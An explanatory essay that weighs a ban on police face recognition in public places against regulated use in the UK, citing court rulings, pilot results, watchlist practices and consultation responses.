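The best argument for banning face recognition in public places gets stronger as the software improves, because a system that recognised everybody perfectly would let the police know who had attended a protest, a clinic or a mosque. San Francisco's 2019 ordinance rests partly on this fear of continuous government monitoring. British civil liberties groups call live cameras intrusive and indiscriminate, according to TechRadar's *UK policing minister promises new facial recognition camera laws*, and nearly everyone the cameras scan is of no interest to the police.

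In the Bridges case, the Court of Appeal held that a scan has a negligible effect on someone who isn't on the list, because the system deletes the data at once and no officer sees it. The court said that scanning many people doesn't make the effect on each of them any larger, and that weighing the effect calls for judgment rather than multiplication.

That reply is convincing for a van that visits a high street for a day, but less so for permanent cameras, because it depends on police continuing to delete the data and on cameras staying rare enough for people to avoid. Holgate and Farbey declined to consider fixed cameras like those in Croydon, or links to ordinary CCTV, because courts rule on the facts before them. Webster expects face recognition to spread into existing camera networks, body-worn cameras and drones. British courts have not yet ruled on this wider use, which opponents fear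 most.

A ban also prevents arrests that face recognition would make possible, and politicians can reverse it. New Orleans banned police face recognition in 2020 and allowed it again in 2022 for certain crimes. Its police later received live alerts from a privately run camera network, but paused the alerts in 2025. Many opponents therefore also argue for limits in case they don't get a ban. Big Brother Watch's *Response to Home Office Consultation on Police Use of FRT* (2026) criticises the technology's spread without any specific law and sets out how such a law should apply. In June 2026 digital rights groups sent the Home Office a list of the minimum protections they would accept, according to Computer Weekly's *Civil society* (2026).

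### Why better software may not be enough

Researchers such as those at PROBabLE Futures, a British university project on AI in criminal justice, are more concerned with how police use face recognition than with whether to allow it. PROBabLE Futures' *Government consultation on a new legal framework* (2026) warns ministers against choosing the easiest option. Errors come from a series of decisions about photos, thresholds, watchlists and checks, and new software changes only one of them. In Detroit, for example, officers did not check Williams's alibi, and a better algorithm would not have made them do so.

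Oswald and colleagues also discuss the claim in Thompson's case that the Met used the same watchlists in different places, hoping someone on them would pass by. Longer watchlists produce more false alerts, so unnecessary names increase the risk to passers-by whatever software the force uses.

Face recognition software has improved far more than police procedures have. Idemia's algorithm, for example, has a far smaller gap in false matches between Black and white women than Cognitec's old one, and no training course for officers has a measured effect anywhere near that. But a force benefits only if it buys the new software, chooses a suitable threshold and keeps to it, and police chiefs did not keep to their threshold in 2024. Forces therefore need rules on how they use the software, even when it is better.

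### The case for regulated use

Police and ministers argue that the technology finds dangerous people whom officers would otherwise miss. Mark Rowley, the head of the Met, said that policing "will fail if it is not allowed to keep pace with criminals", according to Digital Journal's *London police to extend use of live facial recognition, drones* (2026). Shabana Mahmood, the home secretary, called the technology the biggest breakthrough for catching criminals since DNA matching. They could add that the cameras' false alerts are counted, while nobody knows how often officers working from a printed photo stop the wrong person.

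According to a Home Office announcement, a six-month pilot with fixed cameras in Croydon led to 173 arrests, including for suspected rape and kidnap. Crime in the area fell by 10.5% compared with the year before, but the announcement includes no comparison with similar areas without cameras, so the fall may have had other causes. At the 2026 Notting Hill Carnival, police used the technology to stop 86 registered sex offenders and arrested seven for breaching their conditions. Some people will see the other 79 stops as useful supervision, and others will see a large number of stops for seven arrests.

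Ministers also cite strong public support. The Home Office received 1,261 online responses and 588 emails but didn't treat them as representative, so its separate survey of 3,920 adults is better evidence of public opinion.

Some legal experts favour regulated use too. In *Response to Biometrics Consultation 2025/6* (2026), the Independent Reviewer of Terrorism and State Threat Legislation agrees with the government that current law does not give the police enough confidence to use the technology, or the public enough confidence that they use it responsibly. In *Response to the UK Government's Consultation on New Legal Framework*, Gikay (2026) proposes an act of Parliament to set the general rules, oversight and main safeguards, and secondary legislation to set the details for each use. Ministers can change secondary legislation faster than an act as the technology develops.

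The weakness of this layered approach is that Parliament examines secondary rules less closely, although their details determine how many errors people suffer. Police are also acting before either layer exists. On 27 November 2026 Privacy International (2026) reported that the Met had begun a six-month trial in which 100 officers can identify people on the spot with their phones, while Webster was still waiting to see the bill. The government has yet to write the code of practice, which could easily include a duty to record and publish the age of every watchlist photo.
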